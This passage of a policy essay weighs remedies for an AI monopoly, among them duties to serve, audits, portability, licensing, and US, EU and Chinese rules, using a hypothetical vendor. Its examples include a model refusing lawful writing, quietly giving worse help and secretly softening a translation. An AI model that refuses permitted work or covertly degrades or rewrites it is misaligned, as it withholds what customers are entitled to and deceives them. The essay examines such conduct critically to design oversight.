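A company with a duty to serve must accept all customers on the same published terms, with few exceptions. A telephone company, for example, can't cut people off because of their politics. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a similar duty for companies that sell access to foundation models, the general-purpose models that other businesses build on. For OpenAnthropic's customers, this would mainly end bans over opinions. The religious publisher would keep its account for the other eleven books, and OpenAnthropic couldn't drop an editing app for serving Blorple customers.

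Refusals are harder to stop this way. A railway can carry a crate of books without reading them, but an AI model has to work on the text. The law would have to require the company to help with every lawful request of the kind it normally accepts, and list exceptions such as weapons. OpenAnthropic could also accept the manuscript but find fewer of its errors. Narechania and Sitaraman admit that regulators have trouble enforcing equal treatment, partly because businesses that depend on a platform may be afraid to report unequal treatment.

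### Separation and price control

Regulators can check more easily whether a company has stayed out of a line of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying goods for companies they held a stake in, so they had no reason to favour their own coal over a rival's. Narechania and Sitaraman mainly want to separate cloud computing from the businesses that depend on it. If the same rule applied to AI models, OpenAnthropic could sell its model but not own a chatbot or an editing app.

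Independent app makers would then write the hidden instructions and choose the filters, and one could make an app for religious publishers. But every app would still inherit the rules OpenAnthropic had trained into the model. Separation would also force OpenAI to give up ChatGPT, which is a drastic requirement while customers can choose among several companies.

Under price control, a regulator sets a maximum price, usually high enough to cover costs and a reasonable return. This leaves open every channel for enforcing a norm, and it makes refusing customers cheaper. In the earlier tax example, turning away a Blorple customer cost OpenAnthropic $40, but with a price cap of $21 it would lose only $1. Competition would also lower the price, but it would give the customer other sellers to buy from. So a price cap on a monopolist needs to come with a duty to serve. The regulator also has to monitor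 quality, because a company that can't charge more can still save money by making its product worse.

### A public alternative

A government could also offer its own service alongside the private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman are most interested in public cloud computing, and mention a supercomputer that Japan was building for AI companies. They worry that a proposed National AI Research Resource in the United States would end up paying the large cloud companies for computing instead of competing with them.

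A public alternative gives a monopolist's customers another model to use, so both refusals and bans have less effect. It doesn't have to match the best model, since a year-old one might be good enough for the divorce book.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that a government could build a leading model. Private investors already spend enormous sums, and Meta reportedly offered engineers pay packages of $100 million. A state project would have to match such offers, and might mostly replace private investment. Goldstein and Salib would support a public project with a specific goal that the market was unlikely to pursue. If OpenAnthropic were the only supplier, helping people with unpopular but lawful writing might be such a goal.

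But American governments are legally free to choose what they say, so officials could slant a public chatbot as easily as OpenAnthropic slants its model. Public computing is safer because the government would supply the chips, customers would choose which model to run on them, and the Constitution would limit officials' power to turn people away for their opinions.

Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest cooperatives, in which users own and govern a model. Goldstein and Salib object that AI companies reinvest whatever they earn, so there would be no profits to share. Members' votes matter more than profits for norms, but a majority could still vote to refuse Blorple.

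### Taking your history with you

Changing telephone companies used to mean getting a new number and telling everyone, which discouraged customers from leaving. Regulators then made the companies let customers keep their numbers. A similar rule for AI would let the publisher take its past conversations, saved instructions and house style to a new supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a common programming interface, so that an app built on one company's model could send its requests to another's.

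Portability makes all of the channels less effective by making it easier to leave, though it prohibits none of them. It also gives officials almost no say over what a model writes, which makes it a good rule for case 1. In cases 2 and 3, the publisher could export its history but would have nowhere to take it.

### Published rules, audits and appeals

If a company has to publish its rules, its customers can tell a deliberate refusal from a fault. To cover everything that shapes an answer, the company would also have to disclose hidden instructions and the subjects its filters act on. A disclosure duty would still leave the company free to adopt bad rules, and someone would have to check that it follows the ones it publishes.

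An outside auditor could do that by sending matched requests from ordinary accounts. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 requests about Blorple projects and 1,000 similar ones about Greeble projects, and the model refuses about a tenth. The test would usually detect a difference of four percentage points and usually miss a difference of one. To check whether the model gives one side worse help, the auditor could plant 100 errors in each of two similar manuscripts and count how many the model finds in each. Independent translators could check for silent rewriting by comparing the Spanish edition with the original. The main weakness is that someone has to decide which opinions deserve the same treatment when matching requests, and few people would want equal help for a leaflet that recommends vaccines and one that lies about them.

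A right of appeal lets users challenge refusals and bans after the fact. It means little if the people who wrote the rule also hear the appeal, so an outside body would need the power to overrule them. The volume of appeals would limit what that body could do. Suppose a monopolist's model handles 10 billion requests a day and refuses 1% of them, or 100 million. If one refusal in 10,000 led to an appeal, 500 reviewers who each decided 20 cases a day could keep up. If one in 100 did, it would take 50,000 reviewers. It would make sense to give everyone who loses an account a full hearing, and to deal with ordinary refusals by reviewing a sample and correcting the rule.

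### The case for doing nothing yet

Even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib think the best policy might be "nothing, at least for now." They object most strongly to treating AI as a utility. A utility regulator accepts a single supplier and sets its prices and quality. This works for water, where everyone knows what a good product is. In AI, even the leading experts disagree about which research will succeed, so Goldstein and Salib want many companies to make large bets, even though most will fail. They also point out that some of the proposals conflict, since utility rules manage a monopoly while public funding for new companies tries to end it.

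Narechania and Sitaraman reply that regulation can help innovation. When American regulators kept the companies that carried internet traffic from favouring their own services, thousands of other companies could build on the network. Narechania and Sitaraman also cite economists who found that investors avoid start-ups in markets where a dominant platform could crush them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Goldstein and Salib argue convincingly against price and quality rules in today's market. Their argument barely applies to requirements for portability, audits or published rules, which don't dictate what companies invent, and they accept that measures to increase competition are consistent with their analysis. Their argument also doesn't cover a monopolist imposing cultural norms, which does nothing to fund better models.

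### What European law already requires

European Union law contains parts of several of these rules. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain the personal data they have given a company and take it elsewhere. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms, among other things, to let users move their data and not to rank the platform's own products above a rival's. Its 2022 list of covered services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing but has no separate category for AI models.

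The AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document them, give information to the businesses that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, adds that some organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The Digital Services Act comes closest to a right of appeal, because it requires social networks to give reasons when they remove a post and to consider complaints. But legislators wrote these duties for sites that host people's posts, and they are poorly suited to a chatbot's refusals.

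None of this gives a European publisher a right to have its book edited. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression, but as Marciniak explains, it binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so not every decision by a private company gives rise to a Charter claim. He thinks the danger to rights is greatest when people need a service, they can't easily replace the provider, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review is available. European law has done more about opacity than about the other three conditions.

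### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order that lets federal agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies that can distort a model's answers.

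The order applies only to government purchases. It states that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models in the private market, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). But when Trump announced the order, he urged all American companies to join him in rejecting "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

A rule is *viewpoint neutral* if it doesn't favour or burden speech because of the opinion it expresses. The order requires models to be neutral but isn't neutral itself, because its only example of an "ideological dogma" is DEI. Brookings asks what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice. For instance, if a model recommends a wheelchair ramp, an official could call that good advice or an inclusion agenda.

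The instructions for applying the order were much milder. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued them to agencies that December in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". He told agencies to ask sellers for their usage policies, a summary of how they trained and tested the model, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency that wants more can ask about hidden instructions, filters, tests for political bias, and changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government. If a company refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The instructions lapse after two years unless the budget director extends them.

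*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the guidance "relatively limited", since it bans no particular model and mostly requires sellers to provide information. Hickok's *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. By May 2026 the guidance had reached individual departments, as the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) shows.

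Most of the information Vought asked for is what an outside auditor of a monopolist would need. The danger is that, in the final step, officials decide which answers violate neutrality, and payment depends on their decision. A company can give up a federal contract, but if it keeps one, its private customers may also get the approved model.

### China's content rules

China's rules apply to the private market as well. Since August 2023, AI services for the public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm.

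A technical standard from 2024 explains how to test for this. A model has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so to pass, a model has to discuss politics in an acceptable way rather than avoid it altogether. Barthold (2026) adds in *AI + 1A* that the Communist Party vets the data on which Chinese developers train their models.

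Competition protects people from a company's norms far better than from a government's. China has several strong AI companies that compete fiercely on price, but customers who switch between them find the same political rules at each one.

### Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers

If the American government ordered OpenAnthropic to edit the divorce book, it would probably face a First Amendment lawsuit. Barthold, of the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argues that the amendment protects a model's answers.

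Barthold bases one argument on the reader's right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to return a postcard before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold concludes that people have a right to read a text whatever its source, even if no human wrote it.

The other is the company's right to edit. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social networks could remove or rank posts. A majority of the Supreme Court said that choosing which posts to show is an expressive decision, and that a state can't override it to get a better balance of opinions. Barthold thinks an AI company makes the same kind of decision when it chooses training data and what its model should refuse.

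Courts haven't settled the question. In *Moody* the justices sent both cases back for more analysis, giving the lower courts guidance but not deciding whether the laws could stand. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also wondered whether any human choice remains to protect when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida relied on that question when she let a lawsuit proceed against a chatbot company over the suicide of a teenager who had talked with its chatbot. Barthold replies that Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop of paint would land, yet nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects his paintings. That is a good answer for rules a company trains into a model on purpose, but it is less convincing for a slant that nobody at the company intended or noticed.

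The reader's right doesn't help the publisher against OpenAnthropic, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not companies. But the publisher could point to cable television. In the early 1990s most American homes had only one cable operator, and Congress required operators to carry local broadcast stations. The Supreme Court accepted that operators have free-speech rights but upheld the requirement in 1997, by five votes to four. The rule applied regardless of what the stations broadcast, and without it an operator could have kept those stations out of people's homes.

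OpenAnthropic would point to a 1974 case about a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court struck the law down, although many cities had only one paper. The Court later explained that even a dominant newspaper can't stop people from reading something else, whereas a cable operator can block what reaches its subscribers' televisions.

OpenAnthropic looks more like the newspaper if people can still use weaker models (case 2), and more like the cable operator if the law keeps other models out (case 3). Even in case 3, the comparison is imperfect, because the cable operator only had to carry other people's programmes, while OpenAnthropic's model would have to write the text itself. A court would therefore be more likely to accept a duty to keep accounts open than a duty to make the model argue against divorce.

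Barthold rejects this whole approach as "media socialism" and thinks the rulings that let the government balance opinions on the radio were mistaken. He asks readers to imagine a president they dislike deciding what every model must say. This is a strong objection to rules about opinions, but a weaker one to portability rules or a price cap. He accepts that states can regulate an AI company's data practices and security.

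Disclosure rules fall somewhere in between. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that X, formerly Twitter, was likely to win its challenge to part of a California law that required social networks to report how they treated categories such as hate speech. Requiring a company to publish whatever rules it has would probably be safer than requiring it to explain its position on subjects that officials choose.

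### How licensing could lead to case 3

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers regulation the greatest threat to free expression through AI. It argued in about 2024 that someone who dislikes a model is "mere clicks away" from another, while rules that burden newcomers strengthen the existing companies and their norms. Chakravorti similarly argues in *What if Regulation Makes the AI Monopoly Worse?* that regulators who meant to protect the public have raised the risk of consolidation.

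Cato's first point fails in case 2, where no adequate alternative exists. Arithmetic partly supports the second. If every developer had to spend $100 million a year on tests, lawyers and reports, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it, and one with $200 million would spend half.

Requiring a licence for each new model could do more damage. Suppose a follower is three months behind the leader. The leader has worked with the regulator for years and gets its licence in one month, while the follower waits four. The follower is then six months behind. Open-weight developers may get no licence, because they can't recall a model after its release or control how people alter it. If the other applicants gave up, the country would reach case 3 without anyone proposing a monopoly.

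Officials who can delay a licence can also use that power to influence speech. An official could hint that approval would come faster if the model were kinder to the president, and the company might agree without telling anyone. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not coerce companies into punishing speech. But in the same year, the Cato Institute notes, the Court turned away social media users who complained about informal government pressure, because they hadn't shown they were entitled to sue.

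The United States already has a mild form of advance review. According to the accounting firm EY, a 2026 executive order formalized the government's opportunity to examine models before release, which several leading developers had already agreed to voluntarily.

### What cautious oversight would mean

Almost everyone says they favour cautious regulation, so the word needs tests that a law can fail. Four seem reasonable for rules about how an AI company treats its customers:

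1. A heavy duty, such as a duty to serve, applies only to a company with measured market power.
2. The rule governs conduct and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.
3. The rule expires on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.
4. The company and its customers can both challenge decisions in court.

Market share is a poor measure for the first test, because a company with 70% of customers may still have good rivals. It would be better to measure directly whether users can go elsewhere. Each quarter, an independent body could take 500 lawful tasks that the leading model had refused and try them on every other available model. The duty might begin if, for four quarters in a row, fewer than half of the tasks could be done elsewhere at no more than 25% extra cost. These thresholds are illustrations, but a law would need specific numbers. They would also protect developers with strong rivals,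 who would know that the duty didn't apply to them.

A rule fails the second test, neutrality, if replacing "Blorple" with "Greeble" would change what it requires. One rule that passes would require a company to do the work it has accepted or say plainly that it won't. This would prohibit the company from secretly rewriting work or giving worse help, and an official could enforce it without having a view on divorce. The rule should apply to companies of every size, because it amounts to a ban on deceiving customers.

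Expiry dates matter because AI changes quickly and regulators rarely give up powers voluntarily. Officials also sometimes use those powers to punish, which is why courts are important. In 2026, for example, a federal judge found that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.

By these tests, the "woke AI" order does badly on neutrality. Vought's instructions do better and have an expiry date, although he or a successor can extend them without asking Congress.

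### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and a board committee oversees it all. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

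*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls this self-regulation and reports that Dario Amodei described it as only "a start". In a letter published two weeks earlier by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition had instead asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

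| Measure | Legal force | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | Internal checks, outside auditors, board oversight |
| FRONTIER Act | Binding if passed | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Binding if passed | Approval needed before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

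All four deal mainly with dangerous models, so they would do little for the publisher. They also depend on how advanced a model is rather than on market power, which makes sense for biological weapons because a small company's model could be as dangerous as a monopolist's. The four tests are for rules about customers, but they still help show where a safety law could become a law about speech or create a monopoly.

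MONITOR carries the greatest risk of case 3 because it requires a licence. FRONTIER carries less risk. Its July version set duties that grew with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This should spare small companies the worst of the fixed costs. In all three bills, much depends on the meaning of "dangerous". If it covers only threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the regulator has little power over opinions. If it comes to include misinformation, the regulator could block a model for what it says about a vaccine or an election. Courts can normally review a federal agency's decisions, which gives a developer some protection.

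The accord seems to involve no government power over speech, but informality has its own risks. A company can challenge an order in court, but it has no such recourse when a president is merely disappointed with it. The White House has since set up a Super Intelligence Force. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force gave the companies until December 31 to hire their auditors. If it later asked for changes to models' output about politics, the public might never find out.

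Companies are also trying to write the law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to legislators is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

Existing law may offer some protection sooner. The FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers. *FTC to investigate OpenAI, Anthropic for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the agency opened an investigation into possible harms from AI firms a day after the accord. If OpenAnthropic advertised faithful translation and secretly softened the divorce book, the FTC might have a case without a new law.

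### Whether caution would come too late

Narechania and Sitaraman warn of the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments at first know too little about a technology to regulate it well. By the time they know enough, the industry is strong enough to resist. Tests based on measured market power make this worse, because regulators can't act under them until that power exists.

Four quarters of measurement, six months of hearings and a year in court would take two and a half years. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, but Amodei has talked about dangerous advances within 6 to 12 months. In case 2, OpenAnthropic could make its lead permanent while officials were still collecting evidence. The measurements also wouldn't include a model that the company kept for its own research.

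A legislature could avoid some of this by passing the law early but delaying its heavy duties until they were needed. The independent body would start measuring now, and the duty to serve would take effect automatically if customers could no longer switch to another provider. Congress wouldn't have to pass a law over a monopolist's opposition. The less burdensome rules, such as portability, published rules and honest refusals, could apply to large developers immediately. A judge could also order OpenAnthropic to keep the publisher's account open while the case continued, since doing so would cause little harm if the company later won.

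This doesn't answer the objection completely. A monopolist rich enough to block a new law might also get an old one repealed, or persuade officials to choose easier tasks for the quarterly test. If a runaway lead is likely and would take only months, Narechania and Sitaraman are right that governments should act on forecasts, even if that burdens some companies that would never have become monopolists. But if such a lead is unlikely, heavy rules could destroy the competition that now protects customers. Case 3 avoids this dilemma because the monopoly begins only when the government grants the licence.
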